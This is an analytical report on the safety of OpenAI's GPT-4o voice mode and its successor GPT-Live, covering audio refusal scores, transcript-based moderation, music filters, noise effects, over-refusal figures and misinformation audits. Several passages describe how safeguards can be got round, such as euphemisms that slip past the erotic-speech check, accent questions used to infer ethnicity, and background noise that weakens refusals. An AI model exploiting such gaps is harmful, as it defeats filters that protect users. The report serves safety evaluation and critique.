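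They tested whether GPT-4o could follow this rule by telling it to refuse emotion recognition in those settings, then giving it a law office scenario in which a user pressed it to judge a client's mood. It refused for only 43 percent of 174 clips. When it answered, it recognised 85 percent of the happy voices and 48 percent of the angry ones. It refused every time when given only a transcript. GPT-4o therefore followed the instruction less reliably when it received sound, but the pressure from the user makes this test a poor guide to ordinary conversations.

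OpenAI groups nationality with accent as a trait that audio could plausibly reveal, but nationality seems to be in the wrong category. It is a legal status, which no recording can establish. A woman with a British accent may hold an Australian passport, and a British citizen may have learned English in Warsaw. An accent can also hint at race or ethnic origin, which OpenAI wants the model not to infer. A user who can't get GPT-4o to state someone's ethnicity could ask about their accent and guess from the answer.

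### Whether evidence should decide

OpenAI reasonably distinguishes the two categories by what audio can reveal. A model that rates a stranger's intelligence from a few seconds of speech can rely only on prejudices about how clever people sound, so refusing is the honest response. A Scottish accent, however, is audible, and it would be unhelpful and slightly absurd for a model that recognises one to pretend otherwise. Researchers can also test what audio reveals, at least in principle.

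Such tests already cast some doubt on OpenAI's list. In VoxSafeBench, Google's Gemini-3-Flash guessed the speaker's income category correctly 51.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. In HearSay, the Chinese model Qwen3-Omni-Flash reached 61 percent on income and 58 percent on education, and it scored higher when it reasoned step by step. HearSay also tested models on transcripts alone, and even the best result was generally below chance, so the speakers' words do not seem to explain the scores.

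This doesn't mean that income can be determined from a voice. Gemini-3-Flash was still wrong almost half the time, and the recordings may have contained other clues, such as better halls and microphones for wealthier lecturers. But better models may find more evidence in a voice, which would make OpenAI's definition awkward. If a future model could determine income reliably, income would no longer count as an ungrounded inference, and the definition would let the model state it with a hedge, as it does with accents.

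A trait can be harmful to state even if it can be inferred accurately. A lender who wants to avoid poor customers, for example, would find a correct guess about income more useful than a wild one. Some laws already apply regardless of accuracy. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect a voiceprint, and the EU bans emotion recognition at work.

OpenAI trains GPT-4o to refuse to name people from their voices, although the model can identify some famous people correctly. The company evidently considers the harm to privacy sufficient reason to refuse, even when the answer would be correct.

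A rule based on harm also has problems, because people disagree about what is harmful and the same answer may be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks. An accent, for example, can matter a great deal if an official uses it to decide whether to believe an asylum seeker. A cautious developer might refuse almost every question about a voice, including the harmless ones that GPT-4o already refuses too often. It seems best for a model to answer only when the audio supports the claim and stating it is unlikely to hurt the speaker. Under that rule, a model would still refuse to guess a speaker's income, even if it could do so accurately.

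Both kinds of rule govern what the model says about a speaker, but a model can also use a trait without mentioning it. In a test by He and colleagues, GPT-4o heard 43 synthetic voices say "I consider myself a great construction worker" and judged whether each speaker deserved a promotion. It recommended promoting 65 percent of the male voices and 35 percent of the female ones. When the job was makeup salesperson, the figures were 45 and 26 percent. There were only 20 male and 23 female voices, so chance could barely explain the gap for construction workers but could easily explain the one for makeup salespeople. Other versions of the test showed less bias or none.

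If the effect is real, training GPT-4o to refuse questions about gender would not remove it, because nobody in this test asked about gender. He and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, an old idea in computer security that each part of a system should get only the information it needs. A company that wants to judge what applicants say could transcribe the interviews and give the model only the text, which is how ChatGPT's earlier Voice Mode handled speech. The model could still pick up hints from the words.

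## Disallowed content in spoken form

OpenAI checked GPT-4o's conversations for harmful content mostly by running transcripts through its moderation classifier, a program that flags harmful language and that the company already used for text. Transcripts leave out a speaker's tone and accent, which is a drawback for a program that has to catch harmful speech.

Four kinds of output raise different problems for such a check:

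- content that OpenAI already banned in writing, such as instructions for committing a crime
- erotic or violent speech, which OpenAI restricted because hearing it may affect people more than reading it
- copyrighted material, including music
- sounds without words, such as moans, screams and gunshots

A transcript preserves nearly everything that makes spoken criminal instructions dangerous. It preserves almost nothing of a scream, and it includes a song's lyrics but not its tune.

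### How refusals carried over from text

If a user asks aloud how to steal a car, GPT-4o should refuse before any filter has to act. OpenAI had already trained it to refuse such requests in text and found that this training "successfully carried over to audio output".

GPT-4o's refusals of typed requests might not have carried over to speech. The network receives a typed question as a short string of word fragments and a spoken one as a much longer sequence of sound units, so a model that had only learned to react to certain written words could miss them in speech. Perhaps GPT-4o turns both versions into similar internal signals for what the user wants and refuses based on those signals. The card reports no test of this idea, but it fits a network that learned from text and audio together.

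If safety training on text had not carried over to speech, OpenAI would have needed spoken versions of its training examples, in many voices and languages. But weaknesses in the text training may carry over too, so a trick that gets a typed request past the model could also work when someone reads the request aloud.

GPT-4o did well on written medical exams, but OpenAI says it still needs to test whether those results hold for speech.

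To test whether GPT-4o's refusals carried over from text to speech, OpenAI converted its written safety tests to audio and had a classifier score transcripts of the model's answers. The "not unsafe" score is the share of answers that contain nothing unsafe. The "not over-refuse" score is the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. The second score is needed because a model could look safe on the first by refusing everything.

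### The card's conflicting scores

OpenAI published the system card as a web page and a PDF, both dated 8 August 2024, but the results in their main texts differ. The copies of the PDF on OpenAI's server and the research archive arXiv have the same figures.

| Where the scores appear | Not unsafe, text | Not unsafe, audio | Not over-refuse, text | Not over-refuse, audio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
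| Web page, main text | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| PDF, main text | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Web page and PDF, appendix | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The PDF's appendix agrees with the web page, so the PDF contradicts itself. That gives the higher figures more support, but it doesn't prove that the lower ones are a mistake. Willison (2024) wrote on 8 August that the card was available in both formats, but the post quotes none of these scores, so it doesn't show which figures each format contained then.

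OpenAI's *Model Card for GPT-4o*, an undated version for a US government programme called FedRAMP, matches the web page on three of the four scores but gives 0.98 for "not over-refuse" in text. This may be a typing error, since it is 0.89 with the digits reversed.

OpenAI concludes in both formats that refusals transferred strongly from text to audio. In the web page's figures, speech did slightly better than text on both measures. GPT-4o gave an unsafe answer to about 1 in 100 typed requests and at most about 1 in 200 spoken ones, since the spoken score of 1.0 could have been rounded up from as low as 0.995.

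On the PDF's lower figures, the model gave unsafe answers to 5 in 100 typed requests and 7 in 100 spoken ones. One can describe this difference in two ways:

safe answers, audio compared with text = 0.93 / 0.95 ≈ 0.98

unsafe answers, audio compared with text = 0.07 / 0.05 = 1.4

GPT-4o gave 98 percent as many safe answers in speech as in text, but 40 percent more unsafe ones. The difference could be due to chance. If OpenAI had used separate prompts for text and audio, it would have needed more than about 1,080 of each for a gap of this size to be statistically significant. It would probably have needed fewer if it had used the same prompts for both.

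So the claim of transfer is reasonable under either set of figures, but the voice mode appears much less safe under the lower set. By the lower figures, GPT-4o gave an unsafe answer to 7 in 100 harmful requests, which is at least 13 times the rate on the web page after allowing for rounding. It also refused 18 in 100 harmless spoken requests instead of 9. In the PDF, OpenAI gives the over-refusal scores the same note on needless disconnections that it uses for the voice output classifier.

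Misheard requests may have raised both scores. If GPT-4o asks the user to repeat a question, the reply contains nothing unsafe, and a scorer might not count it as a refusal. Counting such replies would show how much they affected the scores.

### Scores for the most serious categories

OpenAI's appendix gives the "not unsafe" score for each of six serious categories, and the figures are the same on the web page and in the PDF. The first column gives scores for the GPT-4o model that ChatGPT already used for text, and the other two give the new voice model's scores on typed and spoken requests.

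| Category | Existing model, typed | Voice model, typed | Voice model, spoken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Illegal sexual content | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Extremist propaganda | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Violent crime | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Non-violent crime | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The two voice model columns give the fairest test of transfer because they compare the same model's answers to typed and spoken requests. The model did no worse with speech in any category. The largest difference is in non-violent crime, where it gave unsafe answers to about 3 in 100 typed requests and almost no spoken ones. Speech itself seems unlikely to make the answers safer, so chance or misheard questions may explain part of the difference.

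The lowest spoken score, 0.98, is for sexual content involving minors, where a single failure is serious. It means about 2 in 100 answers were unsafe. Speech didn't cause this weakness, since the voice model scored the same with typed requests and the existing model scored lower. The weakness doesn't show in the overall audio score, which could round to 1.0 only if requests in this category made up no more than about a third of the test.

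### From speech to transcript to block

OpenAI did not rely on refusals alone. The system around GPT-4o also checked conversations with the moderation classifier, in these steps:

1. The system transcribes the user's speech.
2. The moderation classifier reads the transcript.
3. GPT-4o generates a spoken reply from the original audio.
4. The system transcribes the reply, and the classifier reads that transcript too.
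5. If the classifier flags either transcript under the rules, the system blocks the reply.

Some of these steps may overlap in time, and the card gives no timings. The rules also differ by type of content.

| Rule | Reads the user's words | Reads the model's words | What leads to a block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disallowed content | Yes | Yes | Harmful language in certain high-severity categories |
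| Erotic and violent speech | Yes | No | Erotic or violent language in the user's prompt |

The table follows the card's summary of its safeguards, which limits blocking to high-severity categories. In the card's fuller description, which omits that limit, the system blocks a reply whenever either transcript contains potentially harmful language. The difference matters for mild cases, such as a reply with one crude insult.

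If the narrower version is correct, the two rules leave a gap. Suppose a user asks for a love story set in Venice, and GPT-4o makes it sexually explicit. The prompt contains nothing erotic, so the rule on erotic speech doesn't apply. The other rule covers the model's words, but an explicit scene between two adults may not count as high-severity. The model's training would then be the only safeguard. A user could also exploit the gap deliberately with euphemisms, much as testers of DALL-E used innocent descriptions to get forbidden pictures.

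Speed may be one reason to check the prompt. The system can check a finished prompt before GPT-4o starts to speak, whereas a check on the reply may have to run while the user is already listening. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words per minute, a delay of two seconds would let through

150 / 60 × 2 = 5 words

An early check makes particular sense for erotic or violent speech, because hearing the words is itself the problem and even a five-word sentence can be obscene. Instructions for making a weapon would be useless at that length. This difference doesn't explain why OpenAI left out the second check, which could at least have cut a long passage short.

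The prompt check can also block harmless conversations. According to the summary, the system blocks a reply if the prompt "contains erotic or violent language". According to the fuller description, the prompt has to request erotic or violent content. A woman who describes an assault and asks how to report it would get an answer under the fuller description, but under the summary she might be blocked for using violent language. A pupil who asks about the Battle of the Somme might be blocked for the same reason.

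According to the FedRAMP document, OpenAI's developer policies forbid sexually explicit tools that may be inappropriate for minors but exempt scientific and educational content. The card mentions no such exemption for the voice rule. It also gives no score for the rule, so there is no published figure for how much erotic or violent speech it stopped or how many harmless prompts it blocked.

### When the filter and the model hear different things

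In written chat, the moderation classifier and the model process the same text, but in Advanced Voice Mode, GPT-4o processed the user's speech while the classifier read a transcript made by another program. If someone mumbled or switched between two languages, GPT-4o might understand a request that the transcript got wrong, and the classifier would approve a sentence the user never said. Transcription errors could also block harmless questions, such as a wedding photographer's question about how to "shoot the bride at sunset" if the transcript left out "at sunset."

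These errors affect how much protection the filter adds to the model's own refusals. If the model gives an unsafe answer to a fraction *u* of harmful requests, and the filter misses a fraction *m* of those answers, the share that reaches users is

unsafe answers heard = u · m

If the filter missed one in ten unsafe answers (an invented figure), users would hear unsafe answers to 7 in 1,000 harmful requests using the PDF's lower score (*u* = 0.07). Using the web page's score (*u* at most about 0.005), the rate would be at most about 1 in 2,000. The filter reduces both rates by the same factor, so the conflict between the PDF and the web page still matters.

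This calculation assumes that OpenAI tested the model without the filter, which seems likely because OpenAI presents the scores as evidence about refusals. It also assumes that *m* is the same for every unsafe answer, but a request that gets past the model because of its unusual wording may get past the classifier for the same reason.

### Threats, screams and moans

Better transcription would not solve every problem. Let *T*(a) be the transcript of a recording *a*, and let *C* be the classifier's decision about a transcript. For any two recordings *a* and *b*,

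if T(a) = T(b), then C(T(a)) = C(T(b))

"Get home safe" can be a kind remark or a threat, depending on the tone. If both versions produce the same transcript, a classifier that reads only the transcript can't distinguish them, so OpenAI couldn't block the threat without also blocking the kind remark.

The next table applies the published rules to some hypothetical cases. The transcripts are guesses about what a typical transcription program would produce.

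| Sound from the model | Likely transcript | What might still stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Get home safe" in a threatening voice | "Get home safe" | The model's training |
| A weather report in a sexual whisper | An ordinary weather report | The prompt check, if the user asked for it in explicit words |
| A scream | Nothing, or "Aah" | The prompt check, if the user described violence |
| A moan | Nothing, or "Mm" | The prompt check, if the user described sex |
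| Gunshots | Nothing | The prompt check, if the user described a shooting |
| A hit song, hummed | Nothing | The music filter |

OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in a footnote on its web page. The company says it did not design its safeguards against erotic and violent speech to cover "nonverbal vocalizations or other sound effects", such as moans, screams and gunshots. It also reports some evidence that GPT-4o refuses requests for sound effects in general. The PDF omits the footnote and does not mention the limitation elsewhere.

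The prompt check helps here because users generally have to ask for a sound in words. "Scream as if someone is stabbing you" contains violent language, so the classifier can flag it before GPT-4o makes any noise. But a user could also ask for a scream without violent language, as in "Scream as loudly as you can", and a parent planning a Halloween party might make the same request. The check also can't catch a sound that nobody requested, such as the sudden "No!" that OpenAI recorded from GPT-4o during red teaming.

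A transcript also omits distress in the user's voice. If someone says "I'm fine" while sobbing, the classifier receives only the reassuring words. GPT-4o receives the sobbing too and may respond to it, but if it doesn't, the classifier won't detect the distress.

OpenAI could build a classifier to detect such sounds, as it did for wrong voices and music. This would probably be harder than building the voice output classifier, which can compare output with a recording of the correct voice. A scream may suit a ghost story but be abusive in another conversation, and some moans sound like yawns. If GPT-4o reliably refused to make sound effects, OpenAI could reasonably give the classifier low priority. But "some evidence" of those refusals is a weak basis for relying on them, and the tests that scored transcripts could not have provided better evidence.

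### Copyright, music and the ban on singing

Songs raise a different problem, because someone may own rights in the words, the tune and the recording. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on audio as well as text, so the model might reproduce any of these. OpenAI tested how far the model could repeat material from its training data, but the GPT-4o System Card doesn't report the result.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted content, including audio. It also adapted some of its text filters to spoken conversations. If the speech was transcribed accurately, these filters could detect when the model recited the lyrics of a hit song or a page of a novel, but they could not detect a hummed melody or an instrumental passage.

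OpenAI built filters that detect music in the model's output and block it. The wording of the GPT-4o System Card suggests that they block music in general, not just protected songs. Blocking music in general is much easier, because the filter doesn't have to identify the song or its owner. A filter that looked only for protected music would need a huge catalogue for comparison, and might still miss a famous tune in a different key or at half speed.

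A general music filter also blocks harmless requests that involve no copyrighted material, such as a piano student asking to hear a minor scale or a parent asking for an old lullaby. The GPT-4o System Card doesn't report precision or recall for the music filters, so readers can't tell how often the filters let a song through or blocked speech that merely sounded musical.

For the limited alpha, the small first release of Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI also instructed the model not to sing at all. Singing without instruments may be hard for a music filter to detect because it can blend into expressive speech. An instruction covers such cases without defining exactly where singing begins, but it works only if the model follows it, so the filters act as a backup.

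Willison understood the ban as a way to avoid replicas of copyrighted audio from the training data, and was "really sad" about it. His disappointment is understandable, since ChatGPT's old chain of three models could not sing. But an alpha is a sensible time for a blunt rule, because the rule affects few people and the company can still learn how well its filters work. OpenAI lists copyright among the risks whose safeguards were new or still in development, and says it intends to track how well they work and refine them.

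### Interrupting a conversation in GPT-Live

By 2026, OpenAI could do more about harmful content than block a reply or disconnect the user. It checks what users say to GPT-Live and what the model generates during the conversation. When the system detects potentially unsafe content, it can redirect or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, or show sources of support as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call.

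GPT-Live needs continuous checks on both the user's speech and its own, partly because it listens while it speaks, so a request can change after the reply has begun. A user might ask about garden fertiliser, then say during the answer that they want a kind that can explode. A check on only the opening question would miss this.

Milder responses also let the system act on weaker evidence. As with naming speakers, the evidence needed depends on what a mistake would cost. If a response would prevent harm *B*, and responding by mistake would cost *K*, the system should respond only when the probability of real danger is above

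K / (B + K)

Suppose that ending a harmless call does as much damage as ending a harmful one prevents. OpenAI should then end a call only if it is more than 50 percent sure. If steering the reply costs a tenth as much when it is a mistake, and prevents half as much harm when it isn't, the threshold falls to

0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 17 percent

These invented numbers illustrate why a system with several possible responses can intervene earlier without cutting off many more people. OpenAI could only block, so it had to either wait for stronger evidence or stop more harmless conversations.

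The right response also depends on the type of danger. Ending the call makes sense when someone wants help with a biological weapon, and OpenAI has monitors that may end conversations involving biological or chemical threats. These monitors can also make the service worse for people who repeatedly abuse it, and the company takes action against users where necessary. But a person who talks about suicide may experience a sudden disconnection as rejection. A spoken message keeps the conversation open, and a written helpline number is easier to copy than a spoken one. Someone using the phone hands-free may not see the text, so the spoken message should probably mention it.

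OpenAI says it designed these safeguards to match those of its text models, with some additions for voice. The GPT-4o System Card describes how the safeguards can respond but gives no figures for how often they respond correctly. It also does not specify whether the checks analyse the sound itself or only a transcript. If they use only a transcript, they could still miss a threat that depends on tone, even though the system now has better ways to respond to one.

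## Weaknesses that had no finished safeguard

OpenAI lists four problems for which its safeguards were "nascent or still in development" in August 2024. One is copyright, where the music and text filters were new. The others are spoken misinformation, foreign-sounding accents when the model speaks languages other than English, and weaker safety behaviour when the audio is poor. For these three, OpenAI published only what testers noticed, without rates or sample sizes.

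In the meantime, OpenAI relied partly on enforcing its usage policies, which may deter people from using the model for propaganda but can't prevent problems caused by background noise.

### Noise, echoes and interruptions

OpenAI reports "anecdotal evidence" that GPT-4o's safety behaviour became less robust when the user's audio was poor or contained background noise or echoes. It saw similar declines when people interrupted the model while it was speaking, intentionally or not. These conditions are common when people talk to a phone in a car or kitchen.

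If a tester gets a refusal in a quiet room and an answer next to a running fan, the fan may be the reason. But GPT-4o's answers vary anyway, so the tester might have got the same two results without it. A controlled test would play each harmful request twice, once clean and once with noise added. Let *b* be the number of requests that the model refuses only in the clean version, *c* the number it refuses only in the noisy version, and *n* the total. Then

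change in refusal rate = (c − b) / n

If noise makes no difference, *b* and *c* should be about equal, and the following figure should rarely be above 2:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

For example, if *n* is 1,000, *b* is 20 and *c* is 5, the refusal rate falls by 1.5 percentage points and *z* is 3. That drop is small, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. A few testers talking to the model could hardly detect a change of that size, so what they did notice may have been a larger change or luck.

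OpenAI could fairly easily have added traffic or café noise to its spoken safety tests, and it may have done so without publishing the results. GPT-4o's high refusal scores come from synthetic speech, so they are probably a better guide to how the model behaves in a quiet room than on a train.

### Why poor sound could weaken a refusal

OpenAI doesn't explain the effect, but one possibility is that most of the examples used to train GPT-4o to refuse were typed or clearly spoken. A request with an echo or a loud fan in the background would then be unlike most of those examples, even if the words were the same.

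As a simplification, imagine that the model computes a danger score *s(x)* for a recording *x* and refuses if the score is above a threshold *t*. Noise changes the score by some amount Δ, so the model still refuses only if

s(x) + Δ > t

A small change may drop a borderline request below the threshold, but it won't matter for an outrageous request, which scores far above it. A real network has no single danger score, but the same reasoning suggests that noise would cause the most errors where the model's decision was already close.

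Moderate noise would be the worst case, because GPT-4o would still understand a harmful request but recognise the danger less reliably. Very loud noise could keep it from understanding the request at all. A test with only clean and very noisy recordings could miss this weakness.

The moderation classifier may be a weak backup in these conditions, because the same noise could spoil the transcript it reads.

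Interruptions may work differently. When a user cuts GPT-4o off, the model has to continue a conversation that contains half a reply, but its training examples probably consisted mostly of complete replies. Noise also played a part in some cases of voice copying, so handling noise better might have helped with both faults.

### False claims spoken aloud

Red teamers got GPT-4o to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. OpenAI says its text models have the same weakness, but doesn't say whether GPT-4o ever made false claims unprompted. The testers worried that falsehoods might be more persuasive or harmful when spoken, especially if a user told the model to sound emotional or emphatic.

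A recording of a confident news bulletin can also spread on social media without the request that produced it. The transcript filter is little help because it checks for harmful language, and a calm report of an invented event may contain none.

In OpenAI's own study of more than 3,800 people, GPT-4o's audio clips shifted political opinions 78 percent as much as human-made clips did, and its conversations shifted them 65 percent as much as conversations with a person. The voice was no more persuasive than a human one, but the testers were concerned that speech might persuade people more than text, and that question remained open.

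In February 2026, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl published *Risky AI*, an audit for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They tested ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+ on 20 false claims about health, US politics, world news and subjects of foreign disinformation. They put each claim to each assistant in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request for a script that presented it as fact.

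ChatGPT repeated the false claim in 13 of 60 tests (22 percent), Gemini in 14, and Alexa+ in none. For the script requests, Blachez and colleagues give failure rates of 45 percent for ChatGPT and 50 percent for Gemini in one place, and the reverse in another. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* gives ChatGPT's rate as 50 percent for script requests and 5 percent for neutral questions. With 20 tests of each kind, ChatGPT failed nine or ten script requests and one neutral question, which leaves two or three failures from leading questions.

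Most of the failures occurred when someone deliberately asked for a falsehood. People who asked whether a story was true usually got a good answer. Results also varied by subject, with ChatGPT repeating foreign disinformation in 5 of 15 tests but health misinformation in none. When asked for a radio segment claiming that the hepatitis B vaccine is unsafe, it explained why the claim was wrong. But it did produce a segment about a supposedly leaked document that showed France preparing for war.

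The audit took place about 18 months after OpenAI published the GPT-4o card and five months before GPT-Live replaced Advanced Voice Mode. It suggests that OpenAI had not solved the problem by then, though the safeguards for health claims seem to have worked well. It doesn't show that speech made the problem worse, because the auditors didn't put the same requests to ChatGPT in writing. The perfect score for Alexa+ also doesn't prove that it had the best safeguards. Every claim in the test was false and evasive replies counted as successes, so an assistant that refused to discuss the news at all would have scored just as well. However, Blachez and colleagues report that Alexa+ often explained why a claim was false, which is more useful than a bare refusal. OpenAI declined to comment on the findings.

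A human-sounding voice may also encourage attachment. OpenAI noticed early testers saying things that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered these remarks benign but wanted to study how such attachment might develop over longer periods.

### Foreign accents in the model's own speech

Red teamers sometimes heard GPT-4o speak a language other than English with a non-native accent. This is separate from how well the model understands users' accents, which OpenAI tested with 27 English voices. A native speaker can reliably notice a foreign accent without a benchmark, so the testers' observations are good evidence of the fault. But OpenAI doesn't name the languages or say how many of its preset voices had the problem.

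This mainly affects people who use ChatGPT in a language other than English. For many of them, a slight accent in the model's speech is a small annoyance, but a strong one can make it hard to follow, particularly for someone who is hard of hearing or in a noisy place, and may make the product seem designed for other people. Language learners are worse off because they may copy the accent without realising it is wrong. OpenAI itself raises the concern of bias towards certain accents and languages.

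One possible cause is the way OpenAI controls the voice. It trained GPT-4o to match a sample of an actor's speech, which includes the actor's accent. If the sample is in English and the user wants an answer in Turkish, the model has to keep the actor's voice but drop the English pronunciation. Training that strongly rewards sounding like the sample might therefore help prevent voice copying but also preserve the wrong accent. OpenAI has not said whether this happened.

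Transcripts don't show accents, so to measure progress OpenAI would need native speakers to rate recordings. Ideally it would use several raters for each language, because people from Mexico City and Madrid may disagree about which Spanish sounds natural.

The problem continued into the next generation of models. When OpenAI released GPT-Live in July 2026, it said that the model worked best in some of ChatGPT's most popular languages and might have "a non-native accent or gaps in fluency" in others. In September, developers got a wider choice of voices across accents, dialects and languages, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. On 15 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced GPT-Live-1.1 and a smaller version, GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, with "more natural accents across languages". This describes an improvement over GPT-Live-1, so the new voices may still have non-native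 accents in some languages.

### Independent tests of refusals and background sound

Outside researchers have tested how OpenAI's later voice models respond to harmful requests. *AHELM* (2025), a broad benchmark for models that accept audio, includes spoken prompts that earlier researchers had used successfully against GPT-4o. The table shows how often some of the models refused. Some systems send the audio directly to the main model, while others transcribe it first, as ChatGPT's original Voice Mode did.

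| System | What the main model receives | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o Audio, December 2024 | Audio | 99.4% |
| Whisper-1 with GPT-4o | Transcript | 98.9% |
| GPT-4o Audio, October 2024 | Audio | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe with GPT-4o | Transcript | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini Audio, December 2024 | Audio | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Audio | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio | 51.1% |

These percentages would fit a test of 180 prompts, in which the October version of GPT-4o Audio would have failed to refuse four times and the December version once. That difference could easily be chance, but the gap between OpenAI's models and the others is far too large to be chance. GPT-4o also did about as well with audio as with transcripts, which supports OpenAI's claim that its refusals carried over from text to speech.

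The researchers suspect that OpenAI may have specifically fixed the weakness that the earlier attacks exposed. If so, the high scores are evidence that the model resists those attacks, but weaker evidence that it would resist new ones. *AHELM* also gives each model one overall safety score, with no separate figures for noisy or accented speech, so its results can't confirm or refute what OpenAI's testers noticed.

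Noise might also increase over-refusal if a model mishears a harmless request and refuses it as a precaution. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models including OpenAI's GPT-Audio and GPT-Audio-mini, measures how often a model refuses truly harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones that seem harmful. A third score measures how well the model balances the two. A study of noise would also need both refusal rates, because a rise in refusals could mean that the model is blocking more harmful requests or that it is mishearing harmless ones.

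Wang and colleagues compared typed and spoken requests in VoxSafeBench, which covers English and Chinese. Refusal rates for openly harmful requests stayed high in audio, much as OpenAI had found. Attempts to get around the safeguards lowered refusal rates in both text and audio, most of all when spread over several turns. In the fairness tests, most models scored about the same with clean audio as with more varied audio. That is mildly reassuring about sound conditions, but a model that makes fair decisions in poor sound could still refuse harmful requests less reliably.

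Language had a clearer effect on bias. Several models leaned significantly towards stereotypes, and the same recording could push them in opposite directions in English and Chinese. A developer who tested only in English could miss a bias in Chinese, or correct for an English bias that runs the other way in Chinese.

The models struggled most when the safe answer depended on a sound. When the researchers wrote the relevant cue into the transcript, a reference model responded safely to almost every item, but models that had to hear the cue did much worse. GPT-4o's audio model noticed speech in the background in 57.5 percent of cases but acted on it in only 8.3 percent. The benchmark treats background speech as a privacy cue, presumably because other people in the room could overhear the answer. Even if GPT-4o noticed the speech every time it acted appropriately, it acted on only about one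 in seven of the cases it noticed:

8.3 / 57.5 ≈ 0.14

Gemini-3-Pro noticed the speech in 91.5 percent of cases and acted appropriately in 94.3 percent, so a voice model can do the task. GPT-4o scored low, often hearing the background correctly but ignoring what it meant. OpenAI's testers had described a different problem, which was that they suspected noise disturbed the model's judgement. Cleaning up the audio might help with that problem, but it would make GPT-4o's failure to act on background speech worse if it removed the other voices.

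OpenAI could have published better evidence with GPT-Live. Its red teamers tested what OpenAI calls "audio-specific perturbations", but the July 2026 system card gives no figures for them.

OpenAI also says GPT-Live focuses better on the user's voice when there is traffic or conversation nearby, but again gives no figures. Hearing the user more clearly should help the model recognise dangerous requests, but it would also help the model carry them out. To find out which effect is stronger, OpenAI could replay its synthetic safety prompts to GPT-Live with traffic noise in the background and compare the scores.

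## Why the launch was delayed

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's new voice on 13 May 2024, but ChatGPT subscribers couldn't try it until 30 July. The company had always planned to wait some weeks between the two, but on 25 June it postponed the first release from late June to late July. It gave three reasons for the delay, only one of which clearly concerned safety. Red teaming may well have contributed, but OpenAI didn't mention it in its statement.

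OpenAI's pages give the dates of the testing, the demonstration and the system card. Bloomberg (2024) covered the postponement on the day of the announcement, VentureBeat (2024) covered the first small release, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers* gives the date of the wider release.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Early March | Outside testers start work on early versions of the model |
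| 13 May | OpenAI demonstrates the new voice and releases GPT-4o with text output only |
| 16 May | OpenAI adds a notice to its iPhone app that the new voice is still to come |
| 19 May | OpenAI withdraws the voice called Sky |
| 25 June | OpenAI postpones the first release by a month |
| Late June | The four phases of outside testing end |
| 30 July | A small group of paying subscribers gets Advanced Voice Mode |
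| 8 August | OpenAI publishes the system card |
| 24 September | OpenAI begins the release to all Plus and Team subscribers, except in much of Europe |

### What OpenAI released in May

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 13 May accepted text and images but answered only in text. OpenAI said that audio presented "a variety of novel risks" and that it would work on technical infrastructure, usability and safety over the "upcoming weeks and months" before releasing it. On the same page, the company promised subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, an alpha version of the new voice mode "in the coming weeks".

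More than 70 outside experts had tested GPT-4o by the time OpenAI announced it. The first two phases of the campaign had only 40 places, so the third had probably begun, unless OpenAI's figure included people who tested the model in some other way. OpenAI extended access for red teamers on the day of the announcement, and their number later passed 100. OpenAI had therefore given the public a rough timetable while much of the testing was still to come, and a late finding could have disrupted it.

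Many users thought they already had the new voice mode. Willison (2024) explained the mistake two days after the announcement in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*. The ChatGPT app had offered a voice mode for months, behind a headphone icon that many people had never pressed. When they selected GPT-4o and pressed the icon, they got the old chain of three models, with GPT-4o as the middle model, writing the text.

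Willison wasn't surprised by the confusion, since most people don't distinguish a model from the features built around it. On 16 May, OpenAI updated the iPhone app to show the message "New Voice Mode coming soon" to people who tried the icon for the first time. The confusion also affects the evidence, because a user who praised or criticised "GPT-4o's voice" in May or June 2024 was almost certainly describing the old system.

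### The statement of 25 June

OpenAI announced on X that it had planned to start the alpha in late June but needed "one more month to reach our bar to launch". VentureBeat (2024) reproduced the whole statement, which describes three kinds of unfinished work:

- "improving the model’s ability to detect and refuse certain content"
- "improving the user experience"
- "preparing our infrastructure to scale to millions while maintaining real-time responses"

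OpenAI introduced the point about refusing content with "for example" and didn't rank the three reasons. They match the list from May almost exactly, so the company was announcing that work it already knew about was taking longer than expected, not that it had a new kind of problem. It added that later dates would depend on "our high safety and reliability bar", but didn't publish what the bar was.

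The phrase "certain content" is vague. It could refer to requests for violent or copyrighted material, which OpenAI said it had learned to block by the time of the July release. It fits the best-known discovery from the testing much less well, because when GPT-4o began speaking in a tester's voice, nobody had asked for anything the model could refuse. OpenAI may not have had this fault in mind, or it may have preferred not to publicize it. The company described the fault in the system card on 8 August, nine days after the first subscribers got the feature.

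### The case that red teaming caused the delay

OpenAI may have delayed the launch because testers found faults that called for new safeguards, and it needed the extra month to build them. This explanation holds only if OpenAI would have kept to its original date without that work.

| Step in the argument | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Testers found faults in the voice mode before the planned release | Documented |
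| OpenAI needed new or better safeguards because of those faults | Documented for some safeguards |
| The safeguards were not ready in late June | Partly documented |
| OpenAI would otherwise have released the feature in late June | Inferred from timing |

OpenAI describes several faults that testers found, and since the testing ended in late June, they must have found nearly all of them by the time the launch was postponed. OpenAI doesn't date the individual findings, so it's unclear whether any came as a surprise in June.

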